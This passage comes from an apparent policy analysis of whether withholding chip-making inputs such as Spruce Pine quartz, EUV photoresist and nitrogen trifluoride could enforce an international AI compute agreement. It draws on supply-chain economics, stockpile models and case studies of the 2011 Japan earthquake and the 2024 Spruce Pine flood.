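| High-purity quartz for crucibles | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp; share unknown | United States (Spruce Pine) | Synthetic quartz; other deposits of lower quality | Unknown | Low: almost all silicon wafers, and solar cells |
| Silicon wafers, 300 mm | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron; Chinese firms under 1% in 2019 (CSET) | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany, United States and others | Wafers from other makers; no other material for advanced logic | Unknown | Low: most modern chips |
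| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm; Japan 90% of all photoresist around 2019 (CSET), EUV share unknown | Mainly Japan | Resists based on metal oxides, for some layers | Unknown | Medium: advanced logic and memory |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya and AGC; shares unknown | Mainly Japan | None known | Unknown | Medium: advanced logic and memory |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss, ASML's only supplier | Germany | None known | Unknown | Medium: advanced logic and memory |
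| Lasers that drive the EUV light source | Trumpf, ASML's only supplier | Germany | None in use | Unknown | Medium: advanced logic and memory |
| Neon | Many gas companies; shares unknown | China, Ukraine, Russia, United States and others | Recycling; lower use per laser pulse | Unknown | Low: mostly older lithography |
| Helium | Ras Laffan plant, about 15% of world capacity (ChinaTalk) | Qatar, United States and others | Recycling; other gases for some cooling | Unknown | Low: all chips, medical scanners and other uses |
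| Tungsten hexafluoride | PERIC and several Japanese and South Korean firms; shares unknown. China mined 83.6% of tungsten in 2019 (CSET) | China, Japan, South Korea | Molybdenum, for some layers | 18 to 24 months (Bazilian and colleagues) | Medium: logic and memory |
| Nitrogen trifluoride and other fluorine gases | One Chinese firm makes 55,000 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride a year (ChinaTalk); world share unknown | China, Japan, South Korea and others | Pure fluorine made at the fab, for some cleaning | Short, but no figure (ChinaTalk) | Low: all chips, and display screens |
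| Build-up film for package substrates | Ajinomoto; share unknown | Japan | Films from rival makers, less widely used | Unknown | Medium: processors of many kinds |
| Low-expansion glass cloth for substrates | Nittobo; share unknown | Mainly Japan | Cloth from rival makers; quality unknown | Unknown | Medium: processors of many kinds |
| Gallium | China, 95.7% of primary low-grade output in 2019 (CSET) | China | Recycled scrap; recovery at aluminium plants elsewhere | Unknown | Low: power and radio chips |
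| Indium phosphide | Sumitomo Electric and AXT; shares unknown | Japan and China | Copper cables or other lasers, over short distances | Unknown | Medium: optical links between servers, none in the accelerator |

The qualification-time column has the most gaps, and it is also the most important column for denial. Gallium and indium phosphide differ from the other inputs because an accelerator's logic die contains neither. A shortage of indium phosphide could make it harder to connect thousands of accelerators in one data centre, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making the accelerators.

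No input in the table is known to go mostly to AI chips. Even EUV mirrors and lasers serve the whole market for advanced chips, and most advanced logic still goes into phones, computers and other products.

### Nitrogen trifluoride and EUV mask blanks

Chip making uses a cleaning gas and a glass plate that each come from few suppliers, but the two inputs are very different. The gas, nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), cleans the chambers of deposition machines, which coat their own walls whenever they lay a film on a wafer. The fab feeds in NF3 and breaks it up with a plasma, and the freed fluorine turns the residue into a gas that a pump can remove.

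The fluorine comes from fluorspar, and China mines about 70 per cent of the world's supply, according to the ChinaTalk interview. Chinese provinces competed to build gas plants with public money, and the country ended up with far more NF3 than it can use. Chinese chipmakers need about 8,000 tonnes a year, while a single Chinese producer makes 55,000.

NF3 seems to be a weaker chokepoint than these figures suggest. An explosion that Jackson dates to 2024 took a Japanese NF3 plant offline, but the effect on chipmakers was small. The plant's customers had to qualify new sources, but did so quickly. NF3 is the same molecule whoever makes it, and buyers give every supplier the same purity specification. It ships in ordinary cylinders that cost about $50 each, and millions of them are in circulation. Other plants also had spare capacity.

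Much of that spare capacity is in China, so a Chinese embargo would be harder to withstand than the loss of one Japanese plant. Jackson says an embargo would shut down Taiwan's fabs, which he describes as "100% reliant" on Chinese supply chains. That seems to conflict with another remark in the same interview, that a typical fab buys its gases from everywhere "probably with the exception of China". Perhaps the fabs buy from Japanese or Korean firms that depend on Chinese fluorine compounds. If so, how long the fabs could keep running would depend on stocks and on fluorspar from other countries, such as Mexico. In any case, China has the leverage, so nobody could use NF3 to punish a Chinese violation.

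An EUV mask blank is the unpatterned plate from which a mask maker produces a photomask for EUV lithography. It has to reflect light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The maker polishes a square of low-expansion glass until it is flat to within tens of nanometres, then deposits about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair reflects only a little light. The reflections add up if light travelling down through one pair and back covers a whole wavelength, so a pair with thickness *d* must satisfy

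2*d* ≈ 13.5 nm, or *d* ≈ 7 nm after a small correction for refraction.

The maker must keep this thickness almost constant across the plate. Small defects matter for the same reason. A bump three nanometres high under the layers changes the light's path by six nanometres, nearly half a wavelength, so the reflections around it partly cancel. This creates a dark spot that the machine may print on every chip. A factory therefore needs to find bumps this small across a plate 15 centimetres wide, then avoid or repair them.

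A newcomer would have to learn all this with very few customers. CSET put the whole photomask market at $4 billion in 2019, and EUV blanks could only have been a small part of that. The newcomer would also need tools for inspecting and repairing masks, nearly all of which came from Japan, Germany and the United States. Chinese firms made none at the time. The countries that could deny a buyer the blanks could also deny it the tools to make its own. A buyer that loses its NF3 supplier needs another source of the same molecule, while a buyer that loses its mask-blank supplier needs a second company that has solved the same manufacturing problem. Only Hoya and AGC are known to have solved it for high-volume production.

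EUV mask blanks also have a much narrower use than NF3, because only fabs with EUV machines can use them. Withholding them would therefore affect only countries that already have those machines, including the United States. China cannot buy EUV machines, so withholding the blanks would add nothing to the existing controls on it.

A fab uses NF3 continuously, but one mask can print many thousands of wafers, so a fab that already has its masks could go on printing the same accelerator without new blanks until the masks wore out or became contaminated. A modest stock of spare masks would let it continue for longer. Withholding blanks would therefore delay new designs before it stopped production of existing ones. Counting blanks would also give a poor estimate of chip output, since the number of blanks depends mostly on how many designs a fab prints. AI chips are made in large numbers from few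 designs, so their share of blanks is probably even smaller than their share of wafers.

### Shares, grades and replacements

A supplier's market share doesn't show how long buyers would need to replace it if supply stopped. The helium plant at Ras Laffan has only about 15 per cent of world capacity, but its closure in 2026 caused a major disruption because demand for helium was already about equal to supply and the special containers for liquid helium cost about $1 million each. China's share in fluorspar is much larger, so a map sorted by market share would wrongly rank fluorspar above helium.

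Market shares can also change within a few years when a state is willing to pay. DuPont held 78 per cent of the polishing-pad market in 2014, by CSET's figures, and by 2021 the Chinese firm Hubei Dinglong was also producing pads. CSET gives no share for Hubei Dinglong, so the firm may have been a minor competitor, but expanding a working factory is much easier than starting from nothing.

Many claims that an input has a single source are true of only one grade. Jackson says that only two companies can make wafers of the highest purity, although at least five large firms make 300-millimetre wafers. Photoresist varies even more, since each type works with one kind of lithography. At the time of CSET's map, the Chinese firm Kempur sold resist for circuits of 150 nanometres and coarser, but no Chinese firm sold any for EUV. A chart with a single bar for photoresist combines the two kinds. For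 enforcement, the relevant figures are suppliers' market shares for the lowest grade that a violator could still use to make useful AI chips, which is probably lower than the grade TSMC buys.

In other cases, the single source is merely the cheapest and would be easier to replace than Zeiss. China produces 95.7 per cent of primary gallium, but gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and refineries in other countries could recover it if the price justified the equipment. Other producers left the market when Chinese gallium was cheap. An embargo would raise the price and bring some of them back, though building the equipment would take time.

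### Where a company is based and where it produces

Market-share maps usually assign a company to the country of its headquarters. In ETO's example, a company headquartered in France with all its factories in Asia would count as French. Two inputs in the table show how this can mislead. Both companies that mine quartz at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, have European parents, so a map based on headquarters could omit the United States as a source. AXT, one of the main suppliers of indium phosphide, is headquartered in California but manufactures in China.

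Liu and Turobov count the elements of the AI supply chain linked to a country's companies separately from those located on its territory. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine elements, but only one element is located there. Vietnam's companies are linked to one element, while four are located in the country. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection is enough to show that a government controls the supply.

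For a compute agreement, a government's powers over a supplier depend on whether it hosts the plant or the company is based there. The country that hosts a plant can stop its shipments at the border, inspect its stocks or close it. The country where the company is based can order its managers not to supply a customer, and can often block transfers of know-how and equipment. However, the host country might seize the plant and keep it running, so denying supply is most dependable when both countries agree. Material accounting depends mainly on the host, because inspectors have to visit the plant.

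A supplier's nationality can conflict with the location of its plants. If the United States ordered AXT to stop supplying a Chinese customer, the indium phosphide and the workers would still be in China. China can also withhold export licences for a product that American statistics might count as American. A treaty annex that listed suppliers by nationality alone would give the wrong government responsibility for some of them, so it would also need to list the addresses of their plants.

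### The material shortages of 2026

Maps describe how much each supplier sells, but rarely how much more it could make. The rapid growth in demand for AI chips has tested this spare capacity, most clearly for tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆). By June 2026 its price had reportedly risen by more than 200 per cent and Japanese producers were about to cut output, according to *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200%* (Read, 2026). *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (DIGITIMES, 2026) attributed the tight supply in July to AI servers and advanced memory. In September, *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026) attributed it to memory makers' expansion in South Korea, the United States and China, and to Chinese export controls that had sharply raised the price of tungsten.

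Because both causes were at work, we can't tell from the price rise how much was due to demand. But the rise does reveal a weak point that the older maps missed. CSET named PERIC, the Chinese producer in these reports, only as one of several Chinese gas companies, and did not include gases among its main chokepoints. The weak point was the combination of a metal whose supply is concentrated and a gas that new memory factories need in large amounts, which a chart of overall gas sales could not reveal.

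The shortages spread well beyond gases. In June, *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) reported that suppliers of glass fabric, copper-clad laminates (the copper-covered sheets used to make circuit boards), valves and ceramic parts for chipmaking tools were gaining leverage over their customers. CSET's list of packaging materials included finished substrates but not the glass fabric inside them, which later ran short.

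Some of the products in short supply were not chokepoints. An AI server uses three to ten times as many capacitors as an ordinary server, an analyst told Chen, and Murata, the largest maker of one common type, planned to raise some prices by 10 to 40 per cent. But several other companies make capacitors, and they had all become busy at once. A shortage caused by high demand means that capacity is insufficient, which can happen even in a market with many suppliers. It doesn't prove that any one supplier could stop production by refusing to sell.

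Unlike an embargo, high prices also fund new supply. PERIC is expanding, and customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix, including EUV machines. Even so, Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. If rich customers need years to get more HBM from willing suppliers, a buyer under an embargo would probably need longer, at least where the difficulty is building factories.

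The shortages also suggest that a partial embargo on a general-purpose material would stop production of cheap chips long before it stopped production of AI chips, unless the state enforcing it also controlled which fabs received the remaining supply. Epoch AI notes that when AI chip designers needed more advanced logic in 2024 and 2025, they could outbid phone and computer makers for existing capacity. They could do the same for scarce helium or tungsten hexafluoride, which make up a tiny part of an accelerator's price.

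## Economic theory: when control of an input gives power over the output

AI chip designers can outbid other buyers for a scarce gas, so a state that controls the gas does not automatically control the chips. Political scientists have studied when states can use trade to coerce others, and economists have studied how much output falls when an input disappears. This research was not about AI agreements, but it helps explain why some chokepoints would give a state far more power than others.

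### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms even if they had no presence in America. The sanctions had force largely because America was central to the world's financial network. Farrell and Newman (2019) set out a general theory of this kind of power in *Weaponised interdependence*. Networks that move money, data or goods tend to develop a few hubs that almost everyone uses, because newcomers join where most others already are and because centralised networks are efficient. Companies build the hubs to save money, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against other states.

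The state can cut an adversary off from the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. To do either, the state needs legal or physical control of the hub, and laws and agencies that let it use that control.

Farrell and Newman test the theory on finance and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between about 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies, acting together, can obtain its records and make it exclude a bank. American companies carry much of the world's internet traffic, and the United States has collected a lot of information from them. But it has no legal mechanism for making them cut other countries off, so it has the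 panopticon effect there but not the chokepoint effect.

Denial corresponds to the chokepoint effect and material accounting to the panopticon effect. The second match is looser because a delivery of photoresist reveals less than a payment instruction. The payment instruction identifies the payer, the recipient and the amount, which is what an investigator wants to know. The delivery identifies only a buyer and a quantity, so the investigator has to infer what chips were made with the photoresist.

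Users can also leave some hubs more easily than others. A bank can't leave SWIFT on its own, because it needs to reach the other banks that use it. A fab gains no such benefit from buying the same resist as other fabs. It stays with its supplier because few firms can make the resist and qualification is slow, so it can switch on its own once another firm makes a good enough product. Farrell and Newman report similar patterns in some supply chains, but their detailed evidence covers only finance and the internet. They exclude markets such as oil, which have too many sellers for anyone to control a single point. The neon market is probably like oil in this respect, while the supply of EUV mirrors probably has a single point of control, as SWIFT does.

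Farrell and Newman dispute the older theory of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argue that global networks have many hubs, that dependence runs in both directions, and that the imbalances shrink as competitors fill the gaps. Chip-making inputs provide evidence for both sides. ASML and Zeiss have kept their positions, which supports Farrell and Newman, but Chinese firms have learned to make nearly all the gases a fab uses, which supports Keohane and Nye.

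Farrell and Newman accept that coercion can lead its targets to reduce their dependence on the country applying it. When the United States moved to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman think the United States would lose its position faster if its allies defected, since allies control some of the hubs and could build alternatives to others. A compute agreement would have the same weakness, because it would depend on Japanese, Dutch and German companies.

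### Why a cheap input can stop an expensive product

Economists describe how easily producers can replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 they need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs one steering wheel. At σ = 1 they can trade one input off against another fairly easily. A standard formula for output with such inputs is

*Y* = (0.01*x*^ρ + 0.99)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

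Here *x* is the fraction of one input's normal supply that remains, 0.01 is that input's normal share of costs, and the supply of everything else stays the same. The table gives the resulting loss of output.

| Elasticity σ | Output lost if 10% of the input disappears | If 50% disappears | If 99% disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 18% | 98% |
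| 0 | 10% | 50% | 99% |

A small cut in an input barely reduces output unless the elasticity of substitution (σ) is almost exactly zero. Even at σ = 0.1, which most economists would call very rigid, losing a tenth of the input reduces output by only 0.2 per cent. But a nearly complete cut stops production in every row except the first. A state that wants to stop chip production therefore has to withhold almost all of an input, unless fabs have no flexibility at all.

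The first column is close to the prediction of Hulten's theorem, under which a small fall in one industry's productivity reduces total output in proportion to that industry's share of spending. The theorem assumes that the economy is efficient and that everything has time to adjust. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) keeps the assumption of efficiency but extends the theorem to large shocks, where the loss also depends on elasticities, links between industries and returns to scale. When an input is hard to replace, its price rises steeply as it gets scarcer. It then takes up a larger share of spending, so each further unit lost reduces output by more than the last.

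Baqaee and Farhi still assume that prices adjust and that scarce goods go where they are worth most. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, instead assume that just after a disruption, contracts fix prices and suppliers cut every customer's delivery by the same proportion. In their example, a lasting 5 per cent fall in the productivity of the $500 billion market for integrated circuits costs about $25 billion, because the circuits become 5 per cent more expensive. But a sudden 5 per cent shortage can prevent the production of 5 per cent of all goods that contain circuits. Together, all goods that contain circuits are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss can be about $250 billion.

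The larger figure is an upper bound, reached if the disruption hits every producer of the input and all users follow the same recipe. Losing a single-source input meets the first condition by definition. Fabs nearly meet the second, since they rarely depart from the toolmakers' recipes.

When the supply of an input is cut and prices can rise, the remainder goes to the buyers who will pay the most for it. If making AI accelerators uses 2 per cent of the supply of a gas, and AI chipmakers can outbid other buyers, an embargo would then have to remove about 98 per cent of the supply before they ran short.

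Evidence from American companies suggests that substitution is low at first. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, followed 2,051 firms between 1978 and 2013 and measured how they were affected when a natural disaster struck one of their suppliers. The suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of their customers' costs, yet the customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 10. It would have fallen very little if the customers could easily have bought elsewhere. Their loss of growth was more than half as large as that of the suppliers, whose growth fell by roughly 3 to 4.5 points.

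Nearly all of this effect came from suppliers that were hard to replace, which Barrot and Sauvagnat identified by their differentiated products, research spending or patents. They call this "input specificity", which is unrelated to the share of an input that goes to AI chips. The disasters they studied were temporary and interrupted only part of a supplier's output, and many of the suppliers must have had competitors. A complete and lasting cut-off by a sole supplier should do more harm, although buyers who see a political dispute coming can prepare in ways they can't for a tornado.

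### How substitution grows with time

With more time to adjust, producers can change their mix of inputs, refit their machines and qualify new suppliers. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) cites a study of Indian factories by Peter and Ruane, who found elasticities of substitution between broad categories of materials well above one in the long run but much lower over shorter periods. Firm-level estimates from the 2011 earthquake in Japan are close to zero.

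Figures for broad categories overstate how easily a chip factory can switch inputs, because each category contains many products that can replace one another. A fab cannot replace the silicon in an advanced logic wafer, even with unlimited time to look for a substitute. For most chipmaking materials, a fab's options improve over time mainly because other firms learn to make the same material or expand their plants. Only occasionally does the fab switch to a different material.

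Elliott and Jackson distinguish four periods. In the short run, suppliers, prices, workers and technology are all fixed. Prices and suppliers can change in the medium run, workers can also move to other jobs in the long run, and technology can change only in the very long run. In a fab, qualification largely determines how long the short run lasts. Replacing tungsten with molybdenum changes the technology, so it belongs to the very long run.

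*Market structure and economic sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) is the sharpest challenge to the idea of chokepoint power. It examines China's 2010 embargo on exports to Japan of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Gholz and Hughes chose this embargo as a case where sanctions were especially likely to work, because Chinese producers dominated the market and Japan was a major user. Japan still adjusted well enough to escape most of the harm. They conclude that estimates of a sanction's cost are unreliable if they ignore how the market responds.

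This single episode concerned materials that several countries could in principle produce, so it is a good guide to gallium or fluorine gases but a poor one to EUV mirrors. Japan's adjustment also did not end its dependence. BRG's *When the Chips Are Down*, a consultancy's analysis of chip materials, cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that China had effectively cut Japan off from heavy rare earths again. BRG argues that purity and qualification requirements make quartz from Spruce Pine hard to replace quickly, but does not estimate how long replacement would take.

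### A model of stocks and time

Whether a cut-off reduces output depends on a race between stocks and replacement. Suppose buyers hold enough of an input for six months, and a cut-off removes half the supply. Other sources replace 5 percentage points of normal demand each month, starting at once. The gap is then 45 per cent of a month's use in the first month, 40 per cent in the second, and so on down to zero in the tenth. The total shortfall is

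0.45 + 0.40 + 0.35 + … + 0.05 + 0 = 2.25 months of use.

The buyers have six months of stock, so output never falls, and they finish with more than half their stock left. If the cut-off instead removes the entire supply and nobody can replace any of it for a year, the stock runs out and output stops after six months.

Two variations fall between these cases.

| Supply lost | Replacement | Total shortfall | Result with six months of stock |
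|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 points a month from the start | 2.25 months | Output never falls |
| Half | None for 18 months | 9 months by month 18 | Output halves after month 12 |
| All | 5 points a month from the start | 9.5 months | Stock runs out in month 8 |
| All | None for a year | 12 months by month 12 | Output stops after month 6 |

If supply is replaced at the same rate, cutting off all of it causes a shortfall about four times as large as cutting off half, because the gap is deeper and takes longer to close. Partial cut-offs are therefore much weaker than their size suggests. The model assumes that buyers share their stocks and keep using the input at the normal rate. In practice, some firms hoard, so others run out early. Firms also recycle and economise, which makes stocks last longer.

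Nitrogen trifluoride resembles the case in the first row, because the loss of a Japanese plant had little effect on chipmakers. Tungsten hexafluoride could resemble the case in the second row if a large producer stopped deliveries, because qualifying a new source takes 18 to 24 months. Quartz from Spruce Pine is probably close to the case in the third row, because other deposits and synthetic quartz could gradually replace some of it, but at lower quality.

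EUV photoresist would come closest to the last row if the Japanese government stopped all exports of it. Resist also deteriorates in storage, so a fab can't hold several years' worth. EUV mirrors are even harder to replace, but those in existing machines last for years and in effect serve as a very large stock. Companies rarely publish how much of a material they hold, so outsiders can only roughly place most inputs in the table.

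A country can also choose how much to stockpile. If the world's chipmaking gases and chemicals cost $5 billion a year, as AEI estimates, a country with a fifth of the world's fabs could buy an extra year's supply for about $1 billion, plus storage. The low cost of these inputs makes them attractive as a means of control, but it also makes them cheap to stockpile. Withholding materials works best when they are both irreplaceable and perishable, and few inputs are known to be both.

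### From the input to installed computing power

Stocks add up along the supply chain, so withholding an input takes longer to stop chip production the further upstream the input is. Suppose the Spruce Pine mines stop selling quartz, and that crucible makers, wafer makers and fabs each hold three months of what they buy. The fabs could keep starting wafers for nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is ready about 16 weeks before the chip ships, which adds almost four months. New accelerators would keep arriving for about a year after the mines stopped selling, and longer if we count the time wafers spend inside the fab. If the withheld input were instead a gas that fabs buy directly, and they held three months of it, the last accelerators would ship after about seven months.

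The violator's computing power keeps growing during this lag. If it doubles every year, it grows by half in seven months and slightly more than doubles in the thirteen months of the quartz example. It then stays at that level, except for losses as chips break down, because installed accelerators need no more quartz or gas.

Denying a chip-making input is a poor response to quick violations. A developer that starts a forbidden training run on chips it already owns may finish within months, before any shortage reaches the fabs. Only switching off the chips or cutting their power would be fast enough to stop it. Denial is better suited to slow violations that require a steady flow of new chips, such as building undeclared fabs or exceeding a production cap for several years.

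A determined government could also make its stocks last much longer by reserving them for AI. If AI chips took about 12 per cent of the advanced logic from a country's fabs, roughly as they did worldwide in 2025, then a six-month stock of some durable material, spread evenly across all advanced wafers, would supply AI chips alone for

6 ÷ 0.12 = 50 months.

The country would have to give up its other advanced chips, including those for phones and computers. That would be a heavy sacrifice, but a government that had decided to break an AI agreement might well make it. Low specificity therefore weakens the physical effect of denying the input as well as the political will to deny it.

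### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Elliott and Jackson measure one country's power over another by the damage it can do to the target for each unit of damage to itself. By this measure, a country gets the most power from a small domestic industry whose products are essential to large industries abroad but not at home. Their example is Chinese rare earths and magnets. Spruce Pine fits this description less well. The United States would lose little by forgoing the sales of a few mines, but American companies buy chips made on foreign wafers, so they would bear much of the damage.

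An input's specificity, the fraction *s* of it that goes to AI chips, gives a rough measure of how much an embargo would harm other users. If the embargo cuts all uses by the same proportion, other products lose (1 − *s*)/*s* units of the input for every unit that AI chips lose.

- For high-bandwidth memory, with *s* at about 0.9, it takes away 0.1 units.
- For advanced logic dies, with *s* at about 0.12, it takes away about 7.
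- For a gas that every chip needs, if *s* were 0.01, it would take away 99.

These ratios are based on quantity. The ratios by value are lower, because an AI wafer is worth more than most others. Still, an embargo on a general-purpose material would mostly hit cars, phones and industrial machinery. A helium embargo would also hit hospitals, which need helium to cool their scanners.

An embargo that also hits other industries could be a stronger threat, since a government might risk losing some AI chips but not its car industry. But it would deter a government only if that government expected it to happen, and violations of a compute agreement will often be small or disputed. Few governments would cut off hospital supplies over an undeclared batch of accelerators, and a violator who understands this can break the rules in small steps. A treaty could set smaller penalties for smaller violations,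 or make some of them automatic, but governments would still have to enforce them. A narrow input such as high-bandwidth memory is a more believable penalty because withholding it does so little other damage.

Retaliation weakens the threat further. Elliott and Jackson show that two countries can each have substantial power over the other through different supply chains, and BRG describes the rivalry between the United States and China in these terms. A country that withholds quartz must expect the other to withhold something it needs. Nye sees a benefit in such entanglement because it gives both sides a reason not to start a conflict. It might also discourage both from breaking an agreement, but it would make them reluctant to punish each other for violations.

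Threats also weaken with use. BRG points out that the target learns from each restriction what to stockpile, replace or buy from friendlier countries. A compute agreement that listed the materials members could lose would start this process early, because every member would know from the first day what to store. An agreement that relied on denying materials would therefore have to limit stockpiles too, and inspectors would have to check warehouses as well as fabs.

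## Case reports: the 2011 earthquake in Japan and the 2024 flood at Spruce Pine

Two natural disasters have each suddenly stopped a large share of the world's supply of a material early in the chip supply chain. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake in Japan closed plants that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. In late September 2024 Hurricane Helene closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the world's crucible quartz. Neither disaster caused a general shortage of chips, because production resumed before stocks ran out.

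### Wafers after the earthquake

Shin-Etsu's Shirakawa plant, in the village of Nishigo in Fukushima prefecture, was the largest of the wafer plants that closed. It met about 22 per cent of world wafer demand in 2010, DigiTimes reported after the earthquake, and could make up to 800,000 300-mm wafers a month, two-thirds of Shin-Etsu's capacity. The earthquake stopped the plant completely and damaged some of its equipment, according to a company statement in PROCESS Worldwide's *The First Chemical Production Facilities in Japan Are Back on Line*. SemiconPortal's *Quake damage recovery list* includes three other wafer makers, SUMCO, MEMC and Covalent Materials.

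Shin-Etsu declared force majeure, meaning that events outside its control had released it from its delivery contracts. Evertiq (2011) reported that a month later the company was still repairing the plant, but had begun shipping wafers made before the earthquake and planned to use its wafer plants around the world. The Shirakawa plant resumed partial production on 20 April, 40 days after the earthquake. The company aimed to restore full output by late June or July, according to CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June* (2011).

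These dates give a rough measure of the loss. Suppose output recovered steadily from 20 April and reached its old level 80 days later, in early July. The plant would have lost 40 full days of production and then half of another 80 days, or 80 days in all. At 22 per cent of world demand, the total shortfall is

0.22 × 80 ≈ 18 days of world wafer use.

Chipmakers with three weeks of spare wafers could have covered this shortfall even if no other plant had raised its output. Some fabs depended on Shirakawa more than others, so the average hides shortages at particular companies. World wafer shipments fell only about 3 per cent from 2010 to 2011, and the earthquake probably caused only part of that fall, because demand for chips also weakened late in 2011.

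### A resin plant and a chip plant

The earthquake also stopped Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's plant in the same village as the Shirakawa plant. The company made most of the world's BT resin, a heat-resistant plastic used in the substrates under many phone and memory chips. Packaging firms worried that they would have finished dies and nothing to mount them on, but the plant was back near normal output in about two months, and no lasting shortage followed. The disruption led Mitsubishi Gas Chemical to later build a second plant in Thailand, which made production of the resin less concentrated.

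The earthquake stopped both plants, even though they belonged to different companies and their products, wafers and resin, are used at opposite ends of chip production. A supply map organised by material would not have shown this shared risk.

The worst chip shortage came from further downstream, at Renesas's Naka fab in Hitachinaka. Renesas made about 40 per cent of the world's microcontrollers for cars. ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents, describes a plant that is almost certainly Naka. Its walls cracked, ceilings and cable trays fell, and precision machines broke loose from their anchors. Holes in the roof let unfiltered air into the clean room. More than 2,500 people, including staff from suppliers and customers, worked for two months to restore the plant. Renesas restarted the first production lines in June, ahead of schedule, but its supply did not return to the level before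 the earthquake until about the end of September.

Carmakers lost production for months because they could not buy the same microcontroller elsewhere. One company designs a microcontroller for its own production process, and the car's software is written for that microcontroller, so a replacement would have required months of redesign and safety tests. Shin-Etsu's customers could use wafers from its other plants, and often from its competitors, after some testing. The fab was therefore a tighter chokepoint than the wafer plant, although the wafer plant had a large share of a much more basic material.

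### Economic studies of the earthquake

Economists usually struggle to measure how a supplier's failure affects its customers, because a recession can hurt both at once. The 2011 earthquake struck one region for reasons unrelated to business, so it served as a natural experiment. *Supply Chain Disruptions: Evidence from the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Carvalho, Nirei, Saito and colleagues, 2021) uses records of which Japanese firms buy from which others. It compares firms outside the disaster area that had a supplier or customer inside it with similar firms that had no such connection.

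The following year, sales growth was about 3.6 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the disaster area, and about 2.9 points lower for firms with a customer there. The effect spread to customers of customers and suppliers of suppliers, but grew weaker with each step. The worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 per cent of Japan's output, but Carvalho and colleagues estimate, using a model of the whole economy, that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points that year.

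In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) studied American subsidiaries of Japanese companies month by month. They used the subsidiaries' exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in for output, which American records do not report monthly. In the months after the earthquake, output fell roughly one for one with imports from Japan. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and about 0.03 between materials as a whole and labour or equipment. Carvalho and colleagues, using annual data, estimated an elasticity slightly above one between different materials.

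The difference between the two studies' results fits the idea that substitution is very hard for a few months and much easier over a year, but the studies also cover different firms. A subsidiary that buys parts designed by its parent company is about as dependent as a customer can be, and Boehm and colleagues found more substitution in other multinationals. Their estimate also describes a large bundle of Japanese parts that made up a substantial share of these firms' costs and became scarce all at once, so it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to a single gas or resin. Neither study covers fabs in particular, though a fab with a fixed recipe probably resembles the dependent subsidiaries more than the average Japanese firm.

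The subsidiaries evidently held too little stock to keep producing, whereas the chipmakers that lost Shirakawa's wafers mostly kept producing. This difference may be due more to stocks than to how replaceable the inputs were.

### Why crucibles need such pure quartz

Spruce Pine is a smaller site than Shirakawa but has a larger share of its market. Crucible makers spread quartz sand inside a spinning mould and fuse it into glass with an electric arc. The glass must hold molten silicon for days without contaminating it. Aluminium from the crucible wall would change how the silicon conducts. Sodium, potassium and lithium make the glass crystallise faster, and flakes of crystal can fall into the melt and ruin the ingot.

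*Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (Goodin, 2026), defines high-purity quartz as ground quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities. The best products contain less than 10. According to the American Ceramic Society, Spruce Pine's quartz began deep underground about 350 million years ago, in molten rock with almost no water to carry impurities, and crystallised slowly over about 100 million years. The raw rock still isn't pure enough, so the mining companies crush, wash and sort it, then purify it with chemicals and heat.

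Two companies do this at Spruce Pine. Sibelco is Belgian, and The Quartz Corp belongs to a French and a Norwegian company and has purification plants in Norway. The most repeated figure is that 70 to 90 per cent of the crucibles used for chips are made from the town's quartz. Rewind Asheville traces this to an estimate by Vince Beiser, who wrote a book about sand. No one can confirm it from official figures, because trade statistics mix this quartz with ordinary sand and Goodin gives no world production total.

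Solar cell makers melt silicon in the same kind of crucible and probably use most of the quartz. Chinese crucible makers alone bought nearly 40,000 tonnes of American quartz a year for the inner layer of their crucibles, according to SMM's *US Trade War Impact on Domestic High-Purity Quartz Sand Market* (2025). SMM, a Chinese metals-price service, covers this quartz as part of the solar industry.

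### From closure to restart

Both companies stopped work on 26 September 2024, before the hurricane arrived. A local weather station recorded 24 inches of rain in three days. The county lost power, phone service and internet, and hundreds of roads nearby were wholly or partly closed. Reporters from Hunterbrook visited on 2 October and saw no production at either quarry.

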